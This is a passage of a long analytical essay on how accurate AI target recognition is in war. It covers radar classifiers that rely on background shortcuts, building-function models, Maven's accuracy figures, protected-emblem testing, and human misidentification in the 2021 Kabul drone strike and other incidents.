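Adding images of other vehicles at the test angle made the network worse at recognising the missing ones. At a 45° gap, it labelled 9.0% of their images correctly and mislabelled 89.5% as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. Random guessing would have put 75% in those 30 types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to treat the look of a steep image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30, another shortcut, this time based on the viewing angle instead of the background.

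A developer might not notice the problem, because the network did fairly well on the 30 types, with 68.6% accuracy at the same angle. Only a test on the missing types would show it.

Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the results are label counts without confidence scores. The network also had no option to answer "unknown". The results therefore don't show whether letting the network abstain would have caught the errors.

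Shaya proposes a different safeguard, comparing the radar's angle with the nearest reference angle for each candidate type and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya did not test this rule, and how well it would work depends on which types count as candidates. If only the network's first choice counts, that choice will usually be one of the 30 types with references at that angle, so the gap will be zero and the analyst won't get the image. If all 40 types count, the analyst will get every image taken at that angle. A vehicle that is not in the collection has no reference angle to compare.

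### Earlier warnings and their explanation

Researchers have known about the problem with MSTAR for two decades. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting background that the training and test images shared. They warned against assuming that MSTAR scores would hold in real conditions. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6% accuracy relied on the background for six of the ten vehicles.

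Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the reliance more precisely. They used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are three regions of the image: the vehicle (V), its shadow (S) and the background (B). If v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible, the background's contribution is:

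contribution of B = ⅓[v(B) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(V,B) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(S,B) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(V,S,B) − v(V,S)]

Each bracket is the rise in the score from adding the background to some combination of the other regions. The weights average those rises over every possible order of adding the three regions.

Across eight networks, the background's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's share. The network with the largest background share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a developer choosing by MSTAR score would have picked the network that relied most on the background.

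Li, Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the plants affect how the ground reflects radar. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the background's differed from class to class and followed a similar pattern in the training and test images, so a network could use it to tell the classes apart. When the researchers randomly varied the background's brightness to remove this pattern, the networks relied on the background less. Large networks still used the background's texture, which the change had left intact.

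### Attempts to reduce the reliance on background

As a remedy, Heiligers and Huizing suggested cutting the vehicle out of the image and training on that alone. Peng and colleagues tried this on the MSTAR dataset. Replacing the background did not reduce accuracy when the vehicle outlines were accurate, but it lowered accuracy by 40.9 percentage points when the outlines came from an automatic method. The accurate outlines came from three-dimensional models of the vehicles, and a user can't choose the right model without already knowing which vehicle is in the image.

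Peng and colleagues' own method needs outlines only during training. It pairs each image with a copy that keeps the vehicle and shadow but replaces the background with blank space or random noise. Training penalises the network when its internal features differ between the two, so it learns features that stay the same when the background changes.

This worked well on MSTAR. The background's share of the score fell from 24–44% to under 9% in all six networks. The ordinary networks had lost 48 to 73 points when the background was replaced with other real ground, and the method reduced that loss to less than 5. But when the researchers made the background brighter relative to the vehicle, one network still lost 21.5 points. The replacement ground also came from the same radar and dataset, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work in a city.

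Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, added a second network meant to strengthen features of the vehicle and weaken those of the background by giving each feature a weight. An extra term in the training formula, the regulariser, rewards correct answers based on the reweighted features. On the standard MSTAR test, this raised the accuracy of VGG16, an older image network, from 92.8% to 98.6%, and that of three other networks by between 0.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

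VGG16 also improved from 96.4% to 98.4% on four vehicles at a new depression angle, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on versions of a tank that were not in its training set. On one of those versions, it improved only from 79.7% to 80.2%.

These gains don't show that the networks relied less on the ground. Both terms in the training formula reward correct labels on MSTAR images, where the background helps predict the label, and neither uses an outline of the vehicle. The second network could therefore strengthen background features if they improved its answers. Dong and colleagues report no test with the vehicle hidden or moved to a new scene, either of which would have been better evidence.

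*Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) trains a network to outline the vehicle as well as name it, and to produce similar features for different settings. Its experiments also showed that a common add-on called an attention module, which is meant to emphasise the most useful parts of an image, emphasised the background in some MSTAR images.

Liu and colleagues later tested this network in the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR. It scored 33.6%, the best result among the networks that used ordinary radar brightness images, the worst of which scored 12.9%. Shaya scored only slightly lower, 30.8%, by blanking out the background. *IRASNet* (2024) argues that methods of this kind remain vulnerable to background. It proposes suppressing the background in the network's internal features, because removing it from the image can also remove information about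 the vehicle. Liu and colleagues say they have found no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

### Why a wrong vehicle label is not a civilian casualty

The 22.8% accuracy is for picking the exact type of vehicle out of 40, all of them civilian. It does not measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong vehicle. Confusing two brands of small car counts as an error, although neither is a target. All ten MSTAR vehicles are military, so a network that mistakes one tank for another still identifies it as a military vehicle. No network in these experiments decided whether something was military or civilian, or whether to attack.

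Liu and colleagues combined the two datasets into a set of 50 vehicle types, 40 civilian and ten military, and the best network got 85.2% right. They report only overall accuracy for this test, so the figure does not show how many civilian vehicles the network labelled as military. Even that count might be misleading, because the civilian and military images come from different radars in different countries, and a network could learn to separate them by those differences.

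The missing-reference effect could lead to civilian harm if a military had steep-angle images of its enemy's vehicles but none of local vans and lorries. A network might then classify the vans and lorries as military vehicles. If the military had steep-angle images of the civilian vehicles but not the enemy's, the network would tend to mistake real targets for civilian vehicles. None of the works discussed here tested either case.

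The individual results also vary in how far they can be trusted. Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author, who acknowledges help from the AI model Claude with the code and the drafting. The code is public. Several independent groups had already found the background effect on MSTAR, and Shaya's accuracy on whole images in new scenes is within the range that Liu and colleagues reported. The missing-reference result has less support because it comes from one way of dividing the vehicles and three pairs of angles.

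All of these experiments used vehicles, which researchers can move and image on different kinds of ground. They can't move a school, so to test whether a network recognises a building by its surroundings, they would have to compare similar buildings in different places or alter the surroundings in the image.

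## Recognising buildings from above, and accuracy in the field

Researchers can collect satellite images of buildings in many countries and check how well a model works from one region to the next, though they can't move a school onto different ground as they can a vehicle. Most of this research serves mapping and planning, and its models aren't part of autonomous weapons or decision-support systems. The accuracy figures from military use are mostly for vehicles and other equipment.

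### Why use is harder to see than shape

A satellite image shows a building's roof, its footprint and the ground around it. If an army hands a barracks over to an education ministry for use as a school, all of these may stay the same, including the parade ground where the children now play. Pupils and teachers come through the gate on school mornings, but an image taken on a Saturday would not show them.

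*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset for training models to predict what buildings and land are used for. It has over a million images from more than 200 countries. Each image has a box around at least one site, labelled with one of 63 categories. One category is "false detection", which gives a model examples of wrong candidates. According to JINSA, Israel's target-finding software lacked such examples.

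The dataset includes sequences of images of the same place, so a model can use changes over time, such as lorries no longer parking in a yard. It also includes metadata such as location, time, sun angle and physical size. Location could mislead a model if most of the labelled sites in one district are military, because the model may learn to recognise the district instead of the buildings, much as the radar networks learned to recognise the ground.

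Other researchers have added measurements that an ordinary photograph lacks. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying every building's function in large-scale urban areas with multi-modality remote-sensing data*, combined satellite photographs of Shanghai with building heights and the brightness of the city at night. Their maps gave the correct use for 82% of 1,616,796 buildings, which leaves roughly 290,000 wrong. They also report a kappa of 71%, a score that allows for lucky guesses:

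kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures together imply that random labels in the same proportions would have been right about 38% of the time, presumably because a few uses account for most of the buildings.

Lights at night might help distinguish a barracks, where soldiers sleep, from an empty school that looks the same by day. They would help less in a town under blackout or without electricity.

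People's movements may also indicate what a building is used for. *GBA-UBF* (2025), which presents a dataset of building uses in China's Greater Bay Area, cites studies that inferred use from public transport data, bicycle-rental records and population density over time. A military could try the same with phone locations, but it would risk inferring the wrong use, because parents at a school gate and soldiers changing shifts could both produce a crowd twice a day.

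Training also requires correct answers, or labels, which often come from official records. *Fine-Grained Building Function Recognition from Street-View Images via Geometry-Aware Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024) took its labels from government datasets for New York, Los Angeles and Boston. The Los Angeles labels come from the city's general land-use plan, which may show the intended use of an area rather than the actual use of a particular building. If a record still lists a school in a former barracks as a barracks, training on that record can lead a model to make the same mistake. Testing the model against the record would then count the mistake as a correct answer, because such tests measure only how often the model agrees with the records.

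The researchers also merged Boston's 16 building types into five. Broad classes can be easier to tell apart, but a model with one class for all public buildings could not distinguish a school from a barracks.

### Accuracy from one region to another

WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for testing models under distribution shift, includes a version of Functional Map of the World. According to *OT on the Map* (2026), this version has 523,846 images from 2002 to 2018 and mainly divides the world into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania.

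*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which tests a training method on the benchmark's 62 classes, distinguishes overall accuracy from worst-region accuracy. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that a model labels correctly. Worst-region accuracy is the lowest score in any one region, leaving out a small category called "Other":

worst-region accuracy = the minimum of the accuracies in the separate regions

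Suppose 90% of the images in a test set come from regions where a model labels 65% of images correctly, and the other 10% come from a region where it labels 30% correctly. Its overall accuracy is 61.5%. A military that bought the model because of that score and used it in the last region would get less than half the accuracy it expected.

Places within a continent vary so much that a regional score can mask large differences in accuracy, so *OT on the Map* groups the images by country instead. It keeps the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which is sensible for a study that needs enough data. But a war may take place in a country with few images, and an army would need to know the accuracy in particular towns.

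*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that buildings with the same use can look different because of their materials, the layout of the town and satellite imaging conditions. The paper develops a way to express a model's uncertainty under such differences, using conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible labels instead of one. Researchers take labelled images that the model has not trained on and calculate how badly its output fits each image's correct label. They choose a cut-off that 90% of these images fall within. For a new image, the model returns every label within the cut-off.

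The set of labels should contain the correct one about 90% of the time, as long as the new image comes from the same kind of place as the images used to choose the cut-off. An analyst who receives "school or barracks" has a clear reason to find out which it is, but may not check a result of "barracks, 82%".

Label sets meant to include the correct label 90% of the time can miss that target when the region changes. When the cut-off came from regions with plenty of data, such as Europe and the Americas, the sets missed the correct label more often in the worst-served region than when it came from the "Other" category. The "Other" cut-off exceeded 90% overall but still fell short in the worst region. The paper's own method met the target in every region, but it treats each region as a source of data, so its result does not extend to a country with no labelled images.

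*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) set the same 90% target for the dataset's 2016 images. Its method came close to the target or exceeded it in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but did less well in Asia and Europe, so having plenty of data from a region doesn't guarantee good results there. These results measure how often the model's set of possible labels includes the right one. This is a weaker test than accuracy, because a model can pass it by returning a set too long to be useful.

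A model with 62 classes can mistake one class for another in 3,782 ways (62 × 61), and none of these scores separates the dangerous mistakes from the harmless ones. A military would need to know how often the model labels schools, clinics and homes as military sites in the place where it plans to use it. If few buildings there are military sites, even a low error rate could produce many false positives.

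### Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84%

The best-known accuracy figures for a working military system are for Project Maven's computer vision. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these figures in the present tense in 2026, but the Pentagon has had at least two years to change the software since the data was collected.

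According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, the task in the test was to identify objects, and the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army unit that used Maven in live-fire exercises. Maven was trained heavily on desert data, and its success rate dropped in other surroundings. This change of surroundings is a distribution shift, and bad weather may have been one too.

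Neither account explains what counted as a correct identification. If Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, the figure measures missed tanks but not how often Maven labelled civilian lorries as tanks. If 60 of every 100 labels were right, the other 40 might include civilian lorries, or they might be tanks that Maven labelled as some other military vehicle. The gap between Maven and the analysts is informative either way, but neither figure can be used to estimate how often civilians would be endangered.

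The summary also describes the computer vision as identifying military equipment, such as aircraft and tanks, rather than judging what buildings are for. But it adds that a build-up of equipment may indicate a new or newly active base. Correct vehicle labels could therefore still lead to a wrong inference about a building.

Maven could be useful even during its early deployment, when most of its detections were wrong. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes its use by special operations troops in Somalia. They found the first version so unhelpful that they disconnected it. After a contractor helped them with it, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes during a raid whom nobody watching the video had noticed.

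A separate Air Force experiment in 2021 had a worse result. According to Military Times, Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for intelligence and surveillance, told the news site Defense One that an experimental targeting program was about 25% accurate in real conditions, while its own confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data. The figures come from one officer's summary, which doesn't give the size of the test, but they are an example of software producing high confidence scores on unfamiliar data outside a laboratory.

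Newer statements about Maven are more favourable but less precise. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its software can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. But the result it cites from those exercises is that about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This measures output per person, which can rise while the share of correct labels stays the same.

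CSIS also distinguishes between two things that news reports often call Maven. One is automatic target recognition, which is part of the programme and sends labels to the other, a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System. This system also draws on many other sources, and US Central Command's version used 179 in 2024. The 60% figure doesn't mean that 40% of the targets in the Maven Smart System are wrong, because people are supposed to check the labels and a target may rest on intercepted messages or an old site list without any image recognition.

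Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites a Pentagon official's figure of over 100,000 in September 2026. But SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a US think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, says American agencies still rely mainly on people to analyse imagery. It describes computer vision as mature and attributes the delay to institutions. The claim that the technology is mature is hard to judge without error rates from varied places and weather.

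SCSP lists two proven uses of the technology: monitoring objects and detecting changes from a known baseline. Change detection can detect a new wall or an unusual number of trucks, but it may miss a school that has opened inside an unchanged building. If the school puts up a wall, the software may flag the wall without indicating why it was built.

### What Ukrainian developers say about automatic targeting

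Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones for the front. He told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets, because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in a large offensive, when vehicles move in the open.

Military Times says the Pentagon's figures for Maven support Matviyuk, but he was talking about targets that the software misses, and the figures may measure something else. Missing a tank may lead to the loss of a drone or a soldier's life, but it is a different error from mistaking a civilian for a threat. Camouflage can raise the risk to civilians indirectly, if developers respond by lowering the score at which the software flags an object. The software would then catch more hidden tanks but also flag more vans under trees. The risk to civilians remains when targets are in the open,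 because civilian vehicles are in the open too.

Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said they leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. Matviyuk says this is to protect civilians. Drones used this way are not autonomous weapons, though he also wants to reduce the operator's role over time. The companies sell these products, so they have an interest in presenting them as safe. They have less reason to understate how many targets the software finds, which makes Matviyuk's "less than half" more believable. However, that figure is one developer's estimate, not a test result.

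### One classifier and three videos from Ukraine

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from TNO, the Netherlands' applied research organisation, measured how much accuracy can vary within one war. The researchers took 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine and labelled each by function, such as armoured personnel carrier, military truck or self-propelled artillery. They then used a general-purpose model, which they had not trained on these vehicles, to pick the written label closest to each image.

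The model labelled 81% of the images correctly in the first video, 45% in the second, which was of low quality, and 88% in the third. Its accuracy across all 289 images was about 78%, so a developer who saw only that figure would not know that the model failed on more than half of the images from one video.

The researchers wanted to automate part of verification and validation, the checks that a system does what it should before anyone relies on it. Engineers now look through a model's mistakes by hand for a common cause, such as smoke or snow. The TNO method has five steps:

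1. Run the classifier on test images and record which answers are right.
2. Use a second model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the object's class from each image's embedding.
4. Sort what remains into groups of similar images.
5. Give sample images from each group to a generative model, which describes what they have in common in up to five words.

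The subtraction is meant to leave the surroundings. It relies on an approximation:

image embedding ≈ class average + surroundings

Subtracting the average for "tank" from an image of a tank in a forest should leave mostly forest. The researchers can then calculate the classifier's accuracy in each group to find the settings where it does badly.

They first tried this on photographs of 93 dog breeds, on which another classifier was 90% accurate. Accuracy was 96% for a group of dogs on grass and 71% for a group of 14 blurred or low-resolution images with cluttered backgrounds. When the researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur and black bars to the photographs, accuracy fell to 38%. The method then sorted the images into three groups that largely matched the kinds of damage, but it had left 53% of the undamaged photographs ungrouped.

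The groups of Ukrainian images mostly corresponded to the three videos the images came from. One group of 57 images came almost entirely from the second video, and the classifier scored 44% on it. The generative model described that group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which leaves out the poor picture quality. A list of each image's source video would have been as useful. The team also grouped 2,197 military images from several collections, and most of those groups contained images from only one collection.

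Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons. The embedding model has probably had little training on military vehicles, and these vehicles appear in much less varied surroundings than dogs do. If nearly every image of a truck shows snow, the average for "truck" includes snow, and subtracting that average removes the snow the researchers want to find. They could not determine how much each cause contributed.

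They conclude that the method can't yet replace human checking, though it might help people find problems faster. A numerical check on the groups would not have revealed the weakness. The groups of Ukrainian images scored higher than the groups of dog images for being tight and well separated (0.83 against 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1), although they were less informative. The method can also find only failures that occur in the test images, so it will produce no group for fog if those images don't include vehicles in fog.

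All the vehicles were military, so the 45%, like the radar results, does not measure civilian misidentification. The images were also already cropped to the vehicles, so the classifier did not have to find them. Three videos are too few to show how common such a drop is, but the experiment shows that it can happen within a single war.

### A sales demonstration with a person and a tree

In October 2020 an executive at a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm and said it could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The demonstration video marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. Popular Science describes the episode in *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

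The episode is an anecdote. Popular Science doesn't name the company or say how many other objects the algorithm marked correctly, and the software was on display, not in an autonomous weapon. But the executive was promoting the algorithm's ability to tell two kinds of vehicle apart, and the mistake involved a person and a tree. A buyer who knew that the algorithm classified vehicles perfectly still wouldn't know how it handles everything else in a car park.

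Holland Michel argues that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate, because data from a war are messier than data from development and testing. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, he said this sets them apart from other complex weapons, which also fail. But some errors may be predictable. If a test shows that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for it, and experiments like TNO's are meant to find more of these faults in advance.

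His argument is harder to answer for combinations that nobody thought to test. He gives the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who receive the rating might not know it is wrong and might have no time to check. The drone would be supporting a human decision, so the problem is not limited to autonomous weapons.

### Whether tests include protected emblems

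Just Security's 2026 article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that military tests do not check whether targeting algorithms recognise the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. This gap would be fairly easy to close. The emblems mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and deliberately attacking them is a war crime. The article says the Pentagon has no specific requirement that algorithms recognise aid workers, although a Pentagon directive requires legal review of autonomous weapons.

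The article says the emblems "appear to be absent from training sets" or that models treat them as background noise, but its evidence is indirect, and it cites no inspection of a military dataset. The inference is plausible because much battlefield data shows combat and lawful targets at the front. Aid workers also share features with armed forces. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. A model could match aid workers to armed forces based on any of these features.

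Just Security also suggests that old training data on car bombs may have contributed to a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, after an aid worker loaded water jugs into a car. The article acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how the target was selected. Kraus's review says that Maven did not assist in that strike, which weakens the example considerably, though the case for testing emblems doesn't depend on it.

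The article proposes that the Pentagon add pass/fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to certify that someone had validated it for the local aid organisations and civilian conditions. Under the proposals, the ICRC would lead a working group on wider standards for training data, and Congress would make the Pentagon disclose which algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including algorithms that only supported a human decision.

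Armed forces can also protect such sites by putting them on a no-strike list. Maven's map outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. A hospital on the list has some protection even if the image recognition software doesn't detect the cross on its roof. But a list can be out of date, and it works poorly for a convoy that moves every hour. Software that recognised the emblem would provide a second check that doesn't depend on the list.

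A useful test would have to vary the emblem's size, angle and condition, and use the same sensors as the system, since a radar image, for example, does not record the colour red. Armed groups may also misuse emblems, as Just Security acknowledges, and many aid organisations use their own logos, which have no special status. The tests would also need scenes with civilians and no emblem, so that developers don't train a model to treat a missing emblem as a sign of a target. Ordinary schools don't carry any of the three emblems, so a system could pass the proposed test and still flag a school as a target.

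## What soldiers know beyond the image, and how they still misidentify

An ordinary school has no protected emblem on its roof, so recognising it requires some knowledge of the place. A common argument against autonomous weapons is that people have such knowledge and machines don't. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for military readers, says that people can understand unfamiliar contexts and changing tactics. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally.

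### Six kinds of context

"Context" covers several kinds of knowledge, some easier for software to get than others. The table applies them to the hypothetical school that a program flagged as a command post.

| Kind of knowledge | What a soldier on the street might know | Can someone record it as data? | Do current systems receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people use the place for | It became a school last year | Yes, in maps and site lists | Often, but the entry may be stale |
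| Daily rhythm | Children arrive at eight and leave at one | Yes, over many days of video or phone locations | Sometimes, for places under long surveillance |
| Local custom | Most public buildings here have walls | Partly, in written notes | Not as far as public accounts show |
| What people seem to intend | The men at the gate are waiting for their children | Only through signs such as movement or speech | They may receive the signs and infer the rest |
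| What happened there earlier | The militia moved out two years ago | Yes, if someone writes it down | Partly, through old reports |
| What would be odd if the threat reading were true | A commander would hardly let parents wander in and out | The facts can be recorded, but someone has to compare them | Not as far as public accounts show |

A decision-support system such as the Maven Smart System can store much of this knowledge, but a military has to collect the data first. The military can look up a school in a moment, but it needs days or weeks of observation to learn a street's daily routine.

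The last kind of knowledge is a comparison between two explanations, which a likelihood ratio can express:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the threat reading is true / probability of the same observation if it is false

A ratio of 1 means that the observation does not help in choosing between the two explanations. To estimate the denominator, an observer has to know how often civilians do the same thing. Familiarity with a place is most useful for this estimate, and a program trained mostly on past targets has little information about civilian behavior.

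### Scharre's account of a girl with goats

In *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name, former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre describes a mission near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. His sniper team was on a bare mountaintop, looking for Taliban fighters, when a girl of about five or six walked in a long circle around them with a couple of goats. The soldiers could see her looking at them, and they heard chirping that they later realised was a radio. She was reporting their position, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards.

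In an aerial image, she would probably have looked like a child herding goats. The soldiers understood what she was doing because they were close enough to see where she looked and hear the radio. In this case, the context revealed a threat rather than showing that a suspected enemy was harmless.

Nobody on the team suggested shooting her. When they later discussed what to do in a similar situation, they considered stopping the person and searching for a radio, an option that an analyst watching a video feed doesn't have. A search would let them test their suspicion without killing anyone.

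Scharre says that shooting the girl would have been legal because she was taking part in hostilities, and that a machine programmed to obey the law would have killed her. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the law permits attacks on combatants but doesn't require them. Designers could program a weapon not to fire at children, provided it could recognise them, but they would have to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Scharre's team didn't need one.

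This is one soldier's memory of one mission, so it can't show how often soldiers judge correctly. In an extract from the book, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Scharre argues that whoever approves an attack needs enough information about the target, the weapon, the environment and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, but he doesn't say how much is enough.

### The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

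On 26 August 2021, a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group. People controlled the drone and decided to fire, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

General Kenneth McKenzie described the day of the strike at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and the strike cell, the team responsible for the attack, had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some corroborated the drone footage and some conflicted with it. Reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and others pointed to a compound where ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, was believed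 to be planning attacks. Up to six drones were assigned to watch the compound that morning, and at 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there. The team followed it for eight hours and struck it at 4:53 p.m.

What the strike cell believed about Ahmadi differed sharply from the innocent explanations reported later. The New York Times reconstructed part of his day from security-camera footage, according to TRT World's *NYT investigation finds last US Afghan strike may have targeted aid worker*. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds that he took water home because the supply there was erratic.

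| What observers saw | How they read it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the suspect compound, where the men received a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop for his boss |
| Men loading containers into the car | Explosives | Water |
| The car backing into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport, where a man approached it | A threat close to the airport, with a co-conspirator | Ahmadi had come home |
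| A large fireball after the strike | A bomb in the car | A propane tank behind the car |

Two of these readings depended on small details. The bag caught the team's attention because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An official interviewed for Central Command's investigation said the driver had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly" (Airwars, 2023). People also load full water containers carefully, so this detail did little to distinguish water from explosives.

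The Corolla was weak evidence too, because it is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. Suppose an attacker was certain to use a white Corolla and one civilian car in five was also one. If one car in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, seeing a white Corolla would multiply the odds by five, to only about one in 2,000.

Much therefore depended on the first stop, and US officers have given different accounts of it. McKenzie said in September 2021 that the compound was "very definitely associated with ISIS-K" and that attackers fired rockets from there the next day. In November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the official review, told reporters that the intelligence was probably sound but that the team had wrongly linked it to a particular house and car. If Said was right, the team interpreted the rest of Ahmadi's day based on that mistake.

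McKenzie's timeline also fits a shared commute. The car picked up a man with a bag at 9:05 a.m. and reached the aid group's office half an hour later. At 4:11 p.m. it returned to the same pick-up point and dropped off a man with a bag, then dropped off two more passengers on the way to Ahmadi's home. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but an observer who had watched the car on previous days might have recognised the routine.

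McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to establish a "pattern of life", the military term for a person's or place's routine. Both can be true, because eight hours is enough time to see where a car goes that day but not to learn whether it goes there routinely.

### What the official review concluded

Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom were directly involved in the strike. The public summary of his review, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS [civilian casualties] in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors", communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Said found that the team believed the car was an imminent threat, and he found no violation of the law of war.

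Communication failures limited the context that reached the strike cell. The support team operating the drones could add information only through a secure chat. According to TRT World's *Pentagon absolves itself of misconduct after drone strike in Afghanistan*, Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. He also found evidence of a child in video from two minutes before the strike, though he said it was easy to miss. Trees and a courtyard overhang had blocked part of the view, according to the investigation file that Airwars examined.

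Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the US drone programme, says in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) that everyone was primed to look for another car bomb, and that having less time to decide encourages mental shortcuts. The white Corolla and the computer bag served as cues, much like the similarities a classifier relies on, but people had drawn them from recent intelligence and a single attack. According to Said, the US military never found the Corolla it should have been following.

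The review recommended better information sharing, better checks for civilians and measures against confirmation bias. Zenko says investigators had made the same recommendations many times after similar incidents.

### Whether AI selected the car

Just Security's 2026 article on protected emblems suggests that AI helped pick out Ahmadi's car. As support, it cites the review's finding of confirmation bias, which it calls a common problem with AI. But Said was describing the people who interpreted the intelligence, and the public summary of his review does not mention AI.

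McKenzie gave a different account of how the car became a target, saying "We selected this car based on its movement" at a known place of interest. This fits Kraus's statement that Maven did not assist in the strike.

None of this rules out a role for software, because the public summary is one page long and the Pentagon has classified both the full report and a second evaluation, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). The public evidence establishes that people misread ordinary behaviour and decided to attack. The suggestion that AI flagged the car as a possible target is speculation.

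AI isn't needed to explain the error, either. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) lists the Kabul strike alongside a US strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people in 2015, two years before the Pentagon started Project Maven.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also reject correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and helps the crew fight them, recorded the airliner climbing on a normal flight path, but crew members reported it as an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire, so Aegis was acting as a decision-support system.

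The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew had only a few minutes to identify the aircraft. The US Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. An operator had also associated a military identification signal with the airliner, probably by mistake, but the correct altitude was available on the ship's displays.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew made the opposite mistake by trusting its air-defence system. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the crew accepted its recommendation to fire, killing both people on board the jet. Much of the crew's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little information about other aircraft in the area. Neither trusting nor distrusting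 the display works as a general rule, because trusting it would have saved Flight 655 and distrusting it might have saved the Tornado.

### Soldiers nearby and analysts far away

Soldiers are most likely to have context that machines lack when they are close to a place, know it and have time to watch. They can hear a radio, talk to a shopkeeper or notice that a wall is new. The Kabul strike cell was in Qatar and had no ground intelligence. Reporters who could visit the scene quickly contradicted the official account.

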